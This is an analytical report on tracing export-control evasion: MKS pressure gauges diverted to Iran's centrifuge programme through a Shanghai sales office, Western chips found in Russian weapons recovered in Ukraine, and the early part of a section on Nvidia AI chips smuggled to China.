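Import records show only the last seller, but for some goods an investigator can start with the manufacturer because only a few firms make them. One example is the pressure transducer, an electronic gauge that centrifuge plants need in large numbers. In The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016), Ian Stewart of Project Alpha counts fewer than ten makers. He calls the gauge a "chokepoint technology", meaning that controlling it properly could prevent secret uranium enrichment. Yet between 2009 and 2011, more than a thousand gauges from a leading maker, MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, reached Iran through the company's sales office in Shanghai.

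### What the gauge does

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, so fast that the lighter uranium used in reactors and bombs partly separates from the heavier kind. The rotor has to turn in a near-vacuum, or friction would overheat it. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas slightly further. The operators need to know the pressure at every stage and in the pipes that feed and empty the cascade.

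In an MKS gauge, gas bends a thin metal diaphragm. This changes the capacitance (the ability to store electric charge) between the diaphragm and a fixed electrode, and the gauge measures that change. The diaphragm must be thin enough to respond to the very low pressures in a cascade. It must also withstand uranium hexafluoride, which is highly corrosive and would damage the sensing parts of an ordinary gauge. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that MKS uses materials such as Inconel, a nickel alloy, and makes some of the best gauges in the world.

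Other gauges can replace transducers, however. Drawings of the Pakistani cascades on which Iran based its own show Pirani gauges, which measure pressure by how well the gas conducts heat and are less accurate than transducers at these pressures. A plant that could not get good transducers might still run, but less well. But transducers break often, so a plant that uses them has to keep buying them, and each order is another chance to catch the buyer.

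### How the gauges left MKS

The customer was Kalaye Electric, the company that built Iran's centrifuge plants. It ordered through Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran manufacturer of vacuum equipment, which passed many of the orders to a trader, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili. Since 2005 Jamili had been buying Chinese-made parts from Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai. In February 2009 Eyvaz asked Jamili for 790 gauges. Jamili told Cheng that Eyvaz could no longer buy them directly in England, where another maker, Edwards, is based. Tighter control in England had evidently stopped direct sales, but it led Eyvaz to seek the gauges through China instead.

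Cheng approached MKS Shanghai. According to The Diplomat, the staff told him they could not sell to him directly but he could buy through another Chinese businessman. This middleman was already part of a scheme that had been diverting gauges since 2007. One of the scheme's leaders was Qiang Hu, who became the office's sales manager in 2008.

Exports of these gauges from the United States to China needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes two ways Hu's group misused the licences. One was to use a genuine customer's licence. MKS headquarters would obtain a licence to send that customer a fixed number of gauges, sometimes 200 or more, typically over two years. If a customer with a licence for 200 bought only 120, the group could order the other 80 in the customer's name and deliver them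 to someone else.

The group also invented customers. It told headquarters that a front company, Shanghai Racy System Integration, needed gauges for medical cleaning equipment, and headquarters applied for licences in that company's name. An affidavit summarised by Export Law Blog put the value of the goods sent to Shanghai Racy at $4.5 million.

To hide this, the Shanghai office kept two sets of books. The set shown to auditors from Andover listed every gauge as sold to an authorised customer. The other recorded the real buyers and the prices they had paid, on average 40 per cent above normal.

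Cheng inspected the gauges in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed their serial numbers before they went to Iran, according to *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*, a release from the US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts. Jamili had the gauges shipped in small batches. The Wisconsin Project's summary of the court papers, *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, says this was to avoid attracting the manufacturer's attention.

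### How many gauges, and how many Iran needed

Sources differ on how many gauges Cheng exported to Iran. When he pleaded guilty to six counts in December 2015, he admitted to exporting 185 in 2009. *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, the prosecutors' release on his sentencing in January 2016, gives a total of 1,185 for 2009 to 2011. *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, the immigration and customs agency that helped to investigate, gives "nearly 2,000". The prosecutors' figure is more credible because it is exact and fits the indictment, which according to the Wisconsin Project describes orders for more than 1,000 gauges, worth over $1.8 million, between April 2009 and January 2011. A careful researcher compiling a database would still record 185 as the number Cheng admitted and 1,185 as the prosecutors' count.

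To judge whether 1,185 was a lot, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's total requirement. It assumed one gauge for each of 15 stages in a cascade and five more elsewhere in the system, or 20 per cascade. Iran had installed 58 cascades by early 2012 and 89 a year later:

58 × 20 = 1,160

89 × 20 = 1,780

Cheng's gauges would therefore have equipped every cascade Iran had in early 2012, or two-thirds of those it had a year later, ignoring spares and breakages. If a cascade needed only ten gauges, he would have supplied more than enough for both years. The estimate relies on one photograph and the Pakistani drawings. It is not an independent check on the prosecutors' claim that the supply mattered, because David Albright, who co-wrote it, was also the prosecution's expert witness at Cheng's sentencing. Better evidence comes from Jamili, who told Cheng in June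 2011 that the end user's warehouse held enough for the next six months of projects.

MKS does not seem to have published its worldwide sales of these gauges, so outsiders cannot calculate Iran's share. But Iran's 1,185 gauges equal about six licences for 200 each, so a handful of ordinary-looking Chinese customers could account for them all.

Iran was also a minority customer of one sales office's smuggling scheme, although the gauges ordered for it could equip a national enrichment programme. Hu pleaded guilty to delivering more than $6.5 million worth of gauges to unauthorised buyers. Cheng's orders, worth $1.8 million, come to about 28 per cent of that, or about 20 per cent if his figure includes the 40 per cent markup and Hu's does not.

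### From the photographs to the charges

Well before any arrest, outsiders knew that Iran had MKS gauges. In 2008 the website of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, published photographs of his visit to the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. The photographs show one MKS gauge on a test centrifuge and many more on a cascade behind him. By May 2010 the American television programme *60 Minutes* had shown a photograph of a US-made gauge in an Iranian enrichment plant, and Flow Control's *Fluid Handling Export Concerns* (2010) was explaining to manufacturers which of their products needed a licence.

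The photographs show who made the gauges, but no published court case has explained how those gauges reached Iran. They cannot be Cheng's, because he placed his first order in April 2009, after the photographs were taken. The Institute for Science and International Security suggests that Iran may have bought from people at MKS Shanghai before that order.

| Date | Event | What the public could know |
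|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The Shanghai scheme begins | Nothing |
| 2008 | Iran publishes the Natanz photographs | Iran has MKS gauges |
| April 2009 to January 2011 | Cheng orders more than 1,000 gauges | Nothing about the route |
| May 2012 | US agents arrest Hu on a business trip to Massachusetts | MKS gauges have gone to unauthorised buyers in China |
| February 2014 | British police arrest Cheng, who has come to watch a football match | Little, as the US charges are still secret |
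| April 2014 | The court in Boston unseals the charges against Cheng | The route to Iran, as an allegation |
| January 2016 | The judge sentences Cheng to nine years | The prosecutors' total and many of the e-mails |

The public therefore learned of the route five years after Cheng's first order and more than three years after his last. Part of the delay was deliberate. The grand jury indicted Cheng in November 2013, but the court kept the charges secret because publishing them would have warned him not to travel. Outside researchers connected the Hu and Cheng cases within four weeks after the charges were unsealed, in *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014).

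How American officials discovered the scheme is not public. Stewart thinks they probably learned of Cheng's network from intelligence, because the licensing system had approved the exports. One of the few signs in the trade was an unusual rise in the number of gauges going to the Shanghai office, but a successful sales team would have had the same effect. Nobody reported the case to the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, and the panel could generally investigate only cases that governments reported to it.

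### What it helped to know the maker

So few companies made these gauges that anyone who recognised the instrument in the photographs knew which company to ask. MKS was not a target of the investigation and cooperated with it. Its orders and licences showed what it had sent to Shanghai and who was supposed to receive it. Cheng presumably removed the serial numbers because they might have tied a gauge in Iran to a particular order, as serial numbers had helped inspectors account for missiles in Iraq. Centrifuge cascades work within a known range of pressures, so a large order for gauges in that range should also make a salesman suspicious.

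When a product has only a few makers, they can also affect the market by changing their own rules. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran struggled to get enough gauges after companies reformed their internal controls, governments tightened sanctions and American prosecutors won convictions. The institute says these measures together slowed the enrichment programme. It does not separate their effects, so it is uncertain how much the companies' reforms contributed.

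None of this let MKS follow a gauge after the first sale. Headquarters relied on the Shanghai office to say who the customers were, and people in that office were lying. An independent dealer would have been even harder to check than MKS Shanghai, a wholly owned subsidiary that headquarters could audit. Another maker lost track of its gauges that way. Middlebury Institute's *CNS Experts Quoted in AP Story on Iran's Nuclear Imports* outlines an Associated Press report on gauges that a Swiss manufacturer sold to a company in Taiwan. That company resold them to one in China, which sold them to an industrial firm in Iran.

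Even a successful prosecution did not establish where most of the MKS gauges went. Apart from Cheng's purchases, there is no public list of who bought the thousands that Hu's group diverted. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks it may be impossible to identify the final users without more help from the conspirators, and speculates that the centrifuge programmes of North Korea and Pakistan were among those users.

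MKS now forbids unlawful resale in its *Export Notice*, which covers transfers within a country as well as exports. The Shanghai diversion began with such a domestic transfer, when the gauges changed hands in China before leaving for Iran. But the notice, like an end-user promise, cannot stop a dishonest buyer.

### Copies from China and Iran

The controls can also increase the number of makers. A government told the UN panel on North Korea that a North Korean agent had bought pressure gauges in 2013 and 2016 from a Chinese manufacturer, Shanghai ZhengTai. It said the gauges were copies of MKS designs and that more than ten per cent had failed in tests. The deal looked like a domestic sale between two Chinese companies, and North Korean agents then reportedly took the goods across the border. China replied that ZhengTai was not licensed to export and had never exported anything, although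 the company's website advertised sales to Korea, Russia and the United States.

ZhengTai's sales methods are as much of a problem for anyone tracing gauges as its ability to make them. It sells through more than a dozen Chinese dealers, some of whom replace the labels, so an inspector who found one of its gauges might not be able to identify the manufacturer.

Iran has meanwhile tried to make its own pressure gauges. In April 2019 it opened a vacuum technology centre at its Fordow enrichment site, and a promotional video appears to show staff assembling gauges. Both countries probably still depend on Western suppliers for some components, such as the thin Inconel foil. If so, it may still be possible to control the supply of these components, but investigators would have to watch sales of foil and other small parts as well as finished instruments.

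### Court records as a source

Few smuggling cases are documented in as much detail as Cheng's. Investigators collected tens of thousands of e-mails and chat messages, including more than 60,000 lines of chat between Cheng and Jamili from 2006 to 2013. The messages cover prices, payments, delays and rivals for the same Iranian contracts. Some of them also led researchers to other deals. Albright and Stricker's *Case Study* uses two of the pair's e-mails to document an attempt to buy a Japanese high-speed camera for Iran.

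Messages like these can also establish what a supplier knew, which shipment records never do. The prosecutors persuaded Judge Patti Saris that Cheng had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". However, Stewart (2014), in *Enforcement action continues in relation to Iran's procurement of pressure transducers*, notes that Hu may not have known the goods were for Iran, though he admitted using licences fraudulently. Hu received 34 months in prison.

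Courts test some statements in a case much more thoroughly than others. Cheng admitted to the 185 gauges, and a defendant seldom admits to more than he has to. The larger total came from the sentencing stage, where American judges usually need to find only that a fact is more likely than not. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Jamili in January 2016 as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran, so no court has tested the allegations about the Iranian end of the scheme. The charges against Emily Liu's network are also untested, because all four defendants are fugitives, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Indictments also describe people who have not been charged, and a database that copies their names may be presenting an untested claim as a finding.

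The public does not see all the evidence either. Albright had access to raw material from the case, and his institute put part of its analysis in a second, confidential volume.

Court records also come too late to be much use as a warning. When the Commerce Department told exporters to avoid Cheng, through an *Order Denying Export Privileges*, he had already been convicted and was in prison. The records are more useful for teaching people what to look for. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, for example, drew on more than 40 export violation cases to make training videos for companies.

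### Starks's network of prosecuted cases

Brian Starks, a political scientist, has used such cases on a much larger scale. His University of Georgia dissertation, *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks, 2024), draws on published US government documents to code more than 800 violations of American nonproliferation laws between 2007 and 2022. He recorded the type of technology, whether it was physical or intangible, its destination, and any countries it passed through.

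Starks calls each of these routes a proliferation pathway. The pathway for the MKS gauges would run from the United States through China to Iran. A dataset that recorded only the origin and final destination would leave out China, where the diversion took place. He then combined the pathways into networks of countries linked by illegal transfers, with separate networks for military, dual-use and commercial goods.

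He used an exponential random graph model to find out why some countries have more links than others. The model estimates how much a feature of a country, or of a pair of countries, changes the odds of a link, given the structure of the rest of the network. A one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient θ multiplies the odds by e^θ, so a hypothetical coefficient of 0.5 would multiply them by about 1.65.

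Starks found that a country's economic globalisation and its proximity to others affected how likely it was to be involved in illegal dual-use transfers. He found mixed evidence that countries in more export control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, were more likely to receive such transfers. Any such pattern may arise because group members cooperate more with American investigators, so more of the transfers to them are discovered.

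The dataset cannot separate these explanations because it contains only cases that the United States detected and published. Starks compares the problem to counting victims of human trafficking, who are also largely hidden. Suppose that 100 illegal shipments pass through one country and investigators catch 20 per cent of them, while 50 pass through another and they catch 60 per cent. The dataset would contain 20 cases for the first country and 30 for the second, wrongly ranking the second higher. Starks used only American cases because other governments publish few of their own, so a European manufacturer whose gauges reached Iran without any US connection would probably not appear.

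The data are therefore a good guide to the routes and goods in American cases, and they can suggest where exporters should take more care. They do not measure what share of all smuggling passes through China or any other country. They also cannot show whether goods with few makers are smuggled less often than goods with many, because that comparison requires the number of lawful sales of each product as well as the number of violations. If there were a hundred cases involving ordinary valves and two involving centrifuge gauges, the gauges could be better controlled, or it could only be that far fewer people buy them.

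## Western electronics in Russian weapons

So many Russian weapons fall in Ukraine that researchers can look for foreign parts in the weapons themselves, without waiting for a court case. Russia launched Geran-2 drones on 357 nights of 2025, according to Kharon, and electronics often survive in the wreckage. UN inspectors in Iraq also used labels and serial numbers to trace equipment, but they needed a Security Council mandate to see it.

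### From the wreckage to a trade record

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation founded in 2011, sends teams to war zones to document weapons and trace their sources. In May 2022 its investigators spent a week in Ukraine at the invitation of the country's security service. According to The Japan Times (2022), they took apart every piece of advanced Russian equipment they could get, including laser range finders and the guidance sections of cruise missiles. Almost all of it contained parts from American or EU companies.

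An investigator photographs the weapon, then its circuit boards, then the components on each board. A chip's casing usually carries the maker's name or logo and a part number. It may also carry a date code and a lot code, which identifies the production batch. The date code 2607, for example, means the seventh week of 2026.

The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes the XC2S200, a Spartan-II chip from the Californian company Xilinx, which now belongs to the chip maker AMD. It is a field-programmable gate array, a chip that the buyer can configure for a particular task after manufacture. It also works across a wide range of temperatures, which makes it useful in weapons.

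The investigator then asks the manufacturer who bought the chip. The manufacturer may be able to use a lot code to identify the distributor that bought the batch, and the investigator can then ask the distributor who its customers were. But such chips seldom have individual serial numbers like the ones Sihai Cheng removed from the MKS gauges, so if the distributor split the batch among fifty customers, the investigator would have fifty leads to follow.

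The last step is to search import records for the part number, which works only if someone included it in the description of the goods. In 2023, Shenzhen Bailiansheng Electronic Technology exported this model of Spartan-II from China to OOO Timkom in Moscow. The record identifies a seller and an importer of the model, but it doesn't show that they handled the chip found in the weapon. That chip could have arrived years earlier, and Timkom could have sold its chips to a civilian factory. To link the chip to this shipment, a researcher would need a lot code in the shipping papers or Timkom's own sales records.

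Manufacturers rarely give much help when asked about their parts. In 2026, journalists sent several of them photographs of their components from a Geran-4, a newer jet-powered drone, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in August. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* reports that STMicroelectronics did not address the specific part, Vishay offered no explanation for its part, and CTS did not reply. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre contacted 23 companies about markings in weapons linked to suspected war crimes, nine responded.

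The Geran-4 drone contained nearly 100 foreign components, twelve of which had a readable date code. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so Russia cannot have stockpiled any of the twelve before the 2022 invasion. A Vishay diode went from the factory to a crash site in about six months.

Other weapons contain much older parts. Russia assembles the RM-48U missile partly from decommissioned anti-aircraft missiles, and 95 of its 117 identified components are American, according to Censor.NET's *DIU revealed structure of RM-48U missile and 63 Russian enterprises*. Many of these components may have reached Russia long before the current controls, so a foreign chip without a date is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

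### "Silicon Lifeline" and the components database

*Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, was the first large published survey of this kind. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, produced it with the news agency Reuters. The survey examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic warfare systems. It found more than 450 foreign-made components, according to MacAskill's Reuters article *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022). Russia had acquired them in the years before the invasion.

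Byrne (2024) later told a US Senate committee that at least 80 kinds of component were under American export control. He was surprised by how many of the others, even in advanced weapons, were ordinary commercial electronics. Russia had therefore evaded controls on some parts, but it could have bought many others openly.

The Ukrainian government has since compiled such findings in a public database. NACP, the country's anti-corruption agency, launched it with entries for more than 2,000 components from Russian and Iranian weapons, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, now runs it. Visitors can rotate 3D models of drones, zoom in on a circuit board and see who made each chip, according to DroneXL (2026).

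GUR's *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons in June 2025. By early August 2026 the database listed 5,816 from 202, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. Both totals average about 29 components per weapon. The database has grown because Ukraine has taken more weapons apart, so the increase is not evidence that Russia is obtaining more foreign parts.

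By November 2026 the database held about 6,300 components. Ukrainian prosecutors counted more than 16,000, with markings from companies in over 30 countries. The larger figure may include unpublished finds or several examples of the same part.

Defence24's *Leaky sanctions* reports that 79 per cent of the components in the Kinzhal missile are American, against 45 per cent in the Iskander-M. It concludes that the proportion of smuggled parts is constantly increasing, but the missiles are different designs, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. The Iskander figure also covers only the 140 parts that Ukraine had just published, out of more than 170 that Censor.NET says its investigators had identified.

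### The maker's name and the seller's name

An investigator can read the maker's name from a photograph of a chip, but nothing on the chip identifies the company that sent it to Russia. A list compiled from wreckage would therefore include Xilinx, which made the Spartan-II chip, but not Shenzhen Bailiansheng, the exporter in the trade record.

A company's presence on such a list does not by itself show wrongdoing. About two-thirds of the components in "Silicon Lifeline" came from companies based in the United States. Two of these, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of all the Western parts, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*. Large chip makers would be prominent in almost any pile of scrap electronics. If a company makes 20 per cent of a certain type of chip worldwide and 20 per cent of those in Russian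 weapons, the count gives no reason to think its controls are worse than its competitors'. A 40 per cent share in the weapons would give such a reason, but published lists of brands seldom include the market shares needed for this comparison.

The name on a part may be false. Infineon said that a transistor with its marking, found in a Geran-4 drone, was probably counterfeit. Harting, a German company whose connectors were found in a Russian ballistic missile, said they could have been removed from civilian equipment such as computers. The Insider published both replies in *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие*. Companies have an interest in giving such explanations, but Russian buyers have used ordinary retail goods. Ukrainian investigators recovered eight prepaid SIM cards from drones, all from a Lithuanian operator that sells them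 only in Lithuania. The cards were activated in 2024, when buyers there did not have to show identification.

Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told the Kyiv Independent that his government does not accuse manufacturers of supplying Russia directly. He said the goods pass through three or four front companies in third countries. But he wants manufacturers to be responsible for who ends up using their products.

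Manufacturers may not be able to deliver that, but they do choose their distributors and can stop selling to one that misbehaves. The Swiss company u-blox says it blacklists customers who turn out to have passed its products to Russia. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* reports Jack Watling of RUSI as saying that some exporters do not know who the end user is, while others prefer not to ask too many questions.

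### A few large makers and a great many sellers

A small group of companies makes a large share of these parts, though the group is larger than the one that makes centrifuge gauges. Kharon found that a Ukrainian military database had logged parts from STMicroelectronics 270 times, more than twice as often as parts from any other European manufacturer. Even a single device can contain parts from many manufacturers. The Kometa, a satellite navigation module that resists jamming, has 37 foreign components from nearly two dozen manufacturers, according to UA.News' *The Main Intelligence Directorate (GUR) has uncovered foreign components*.

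Chips become much harder to trace after the first sale because they are small and cheap, and manufacturers sell huge numbers of them through distributors, who sell to smaller dealers. B4Ukraine reports that Reuters found more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components in Russian customs records for the three months after the invasion, or over 150 a day. TechRadar cites an investigation that counted nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia from 2022 to 2024, worth close to $4 billion. The average shipment was worth about $5,000.

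Some sellers are inside Russia. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, several companies that governments later sanctioned as part of the Russian defence industry made thousands of payments to Compel, a Russian electronics distributor, between January 2022 and January 2023. A foreign dealer who sold to Compel might not have known which of Compel's customers would receive the goods.

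The trade becomes more concentrated again near the weapons plants. Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers* reports that in July 2022 CAR's investigators found identical circuit boards in the satellite navigation units of three types of cruise missile and a guided rocket. One company, VNIIR-Progress, develops the Kometa module and is its main manufacturer. It gets components through a sister company, which buys from Chinese distributors and Russian intermediaries. Ukrainian intelligence says that orders for the module exceeded 100,000 in 2026. A shortage of one chip could therefore affect several weapons, but the company that places the orders is in Russia, where Western inspectors cannot audit it.

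Governments have mostly acted against the intermediaries. In one decision, the Council of the EU added 27 entities, some outside Russia, to its list of supporters of the Russian arms industry, citing the role of electronic components as one reason. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR discloses data on foreign tech equipment* reports that GUR also wants manufacturers to audit their distributors and trace each recovered component back through the supply chain.

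### The Common High Priority List

A customs officer or bank clerk cannot investigate every cheap chip. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan therefore agreed on the Common High Priority List, which contains 50 HS codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Customs declarations already include these codes, so an exporter or bank can select these goods for extra checks without understanding the electronics. Researchers can also use the codes to follow the trade in national statistics. But these codes are as broad and as easy to misdeclare as other HS codes.

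The table shows the list's six tiers, with findings from the first (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) and second (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) editions of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, publishes the tracker quarterly.

| Tier | Goods | What happened to Russia's imports after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source, but it sends less than Dutch suppliers alone once did |
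| 2 | Wireless equipment, satellite navigation, passive electronics | Russia pays its non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price. Some network equipment may arrive through Kazakhstan |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | India was briefly the second-largest source in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced Western sellers, and imports probably fell little |
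| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | The only tier in which imports grew. Russia pays China about four times what other customers pay |

China now provides 75 to 85 per cent of the listed goods, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war, but its sales have not risen in every category. Its share of parts for transmission, radar and display equipment rose from 39 to 81 per cent while the value of those sales fell by more than half, so Russia's total imports of these parts must have fallen by at least three-quarters.

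Hong Kong took over most of the trade in two important groups of integrated circuits. KSE suspects that many of these chips still come from Western manufacturers and that dealers in Hong Kong have re-exported them at a higher price. National statistics cannot confirm or rule this out, because China and Hong Kong import so many of these goods for other reasons that Russia's portion does not stand out.

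India's trade shows how quickly a route can open and close. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods in an average month. In August 2024 sales reached $137 million. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions, and in September sales fell to $7 million. The warning probably reduced the trade, although some of the goods may have moved to a route where less trade is reported.

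### Did imports fall by a tenth or by half?

KSE's own studies differ widely on how far Russia's imports have fallen. The KSE Institute (2024) found that Russia had imported $8.77 billion worth of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of goods critical to the arms industry came to more than $22 billion, according to the institute's summary, *How 🇷🇺 Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. But according to the 2026 tracker, imports of listed goods have been down by more than half for an extended period.

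The studies cover different periods and appear to use different data. For the years up to 2023, researchers could obtain fairly complete records of individual shipments into Russia. These became patchy after Russia closed its official trade data. The tracker relies on exports reported by other countries, which have a reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of data and found that exporting countries report too little, and that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the gap. They conclude that their figures undercount the trade.

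Undercounting exaggerates the fall in Russia's imports only if it has grown since the invasion. Suppose imports fell from 100 to 90, and Russia's trading partners reported all of them before the war but only half afterwards. The reported total would fall from 100 to 45, making a 10 per cent decline look like 55 per cent. Concealment would have to be this extensive to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely, but it could explain part of it.

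According to the tracker, the countries with available data account for 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports. But that share covers all imports, and a country that publishes data can still leave out sensitive sales. The United Arab Emirates, which provided about 5 per cent of the listed goods in 2023, publishes no usable figures. Thailand's data stop in February 2025, its highest month on record.

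### What the higher prices mean

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate the premium Russia pays by comparing its prices with those other buyers pay for goods under the same code. In 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for Chinese goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300 per cent. But across all suppliers, its premium over the world price was below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

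The two figures can both be right because they use different benchmarks. If a Chinese factory charges other buyers $1 for a part, the world average price is $3 and Russia pays $4, the premium is 300 per cent over the Chinese price but 33 per cent over the world price. Russia's non-Chinese suppliers also lower the overall figure, since they charge little or no premium for the two tiers with the most trade.

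The controls did not cause the whole premium. Russia already paid more than China's other customers in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. If it had paid twice as much as they did then and four times as much in 2025, its relative price would have doubled since the invasion. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024 and by 9 per cent for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 per cent relative to those for other buyers (1.87 / 1.09 = 1.72).

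Price comparisons within an HS code can also mislead because the average price rises if Russian factories switch from simple chips to advanced ones under the same code, even if no seller has raised its prices. And a higher price does not always matter. A chip that costs $20 instead of $5 adds little to the cost of a cruise missile. Quadrupling the price of machine tools could limit how many a factory buys, although machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown.

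### Failure, or cost and delay

*Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, a paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, argues that the controls were failing. It puts Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 at $12.5 billion and says they had essentially returned to their pre-invasion level. Later evidence supports this. Parts made in 2026 have been found in Russian weapons, and Ukrainian intelligence said in August of that year that Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in a month.

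The tracker supports the more favourable view. Russia needs far more components than it did in peacetime, so even stable imports would be less than it would otherwise have bought. It has lost almost all its direct trade with Western sellers and pays more to Chinese ones. Some Russian equipment now uses Chinese chips for important functions. The main chip in one jam-resistant antenna, for example, came from the Beijing Microelectronics Technology Institute, according to dev.ua. Redesigning a product around a Chinese chip takes engineers' time but also makes Russia less vulnerable to Western controls.

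Both views are consistent with Russia getting some components and paying more for them. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know how many weapons Russia would have built without the controls. Factory records of production lines that stopped for lack of a part would be the best evidence, but they are unlikely to become public. In November 2026 Russia's security service, the FSB, barred people from giving foreigners information about foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). Import records with part numbers and prices would also help, because researchers could compare what Russia and other buyers paid for the same chip.

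The order does not affect wreckage in Ukraine, where investigators could use date codes to measure delay. For each type of weapon, they could record the time between a part's manufacture and the weapon's use, and track the monthly median. If Russia were using up old stocks, the median would rise by about a month every month. If new parts arrived as easily as before, it would stay roughly level, and an effective new restriction should make it jump. The Geran-4's diode took six months from manufacture to use, but nobody has published a comparable figure from before the war, so this does not show whether controls slowed it down. The drone's twelve dated parts may also be unrepresentative, since nearly 90 others had no readable date.

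## AI chips smuggled to China and how the evidence was gathered

Foreign researchers cannot enter the data centres in China where smuggled AI chips run, so they cannot take the hardware apart as investigators in Ukraine do with captured missiles. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, give the lack of recovered hardware as one reason detailed evidence is scarce. They wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Public knowledge of the trade comes from Chinese purchasing records, online offers, trade data, criminal charges and traders who talk to reporters. Almost all of it concerns chips from the Californian company Nvidia.

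### The American rules since 2022

On 31 August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the US government had blocked exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Hong Kong with immediate effect, according to a timeline by Gamers Nexus, a hardware news outlet. The Commerce Department's general rule followed on 7 October, according to Burgiss (2025) in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that American exporters have since needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, which the department refuses by default.

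The rules define chips by performance rather than by name. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing in a Texas court, they cover any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, a measure that is roughly the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. They also cover chips that score at least 1,600 and pack a lot of performance into a small area.

Nvidia adapted its chips to the first version of the rules and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department extended the controls to both. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then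 restricted H20 imports itself.

In December 2025, President Trump announced he would permit sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A January 2026 rule lets the Commerce Department license such sales case by case. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate of 900,000.

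Both figures are ceilings, and the number of chips actually delivered may be far lower. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers. Deliveries also depend on Beijing, which discourages purchases of American AI chips. It made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

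| Chip | When American companies could sell it to China freely | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Until 31 August 2022 | Licence needed and refused by default |
| A800, H800 | Until the October 2023 rule took effect | The same |
| H20 | From 2024 to April 2025 | Licence needed. US policy eased in July 2025, but China restricted imports |
| H200 | Never | Refused by default until January 2026, then decided case by case |
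| B200, B300 (the Blackwell generation) | Never | Refused by default |

### When a chip counts as smuggled

A restricted chip in a Chinese data centre is evidence of smuggling only if someone can show when it arrived, because the export rules changed. An A800 shipped to Shanghai in June 2023 was normally a lawful import, but a year later exporting the same model from the United States required a licence that the exporter would almost certainly not have obtained. Even an A100 may come from stocks that Chinese companies built up before the first ban.

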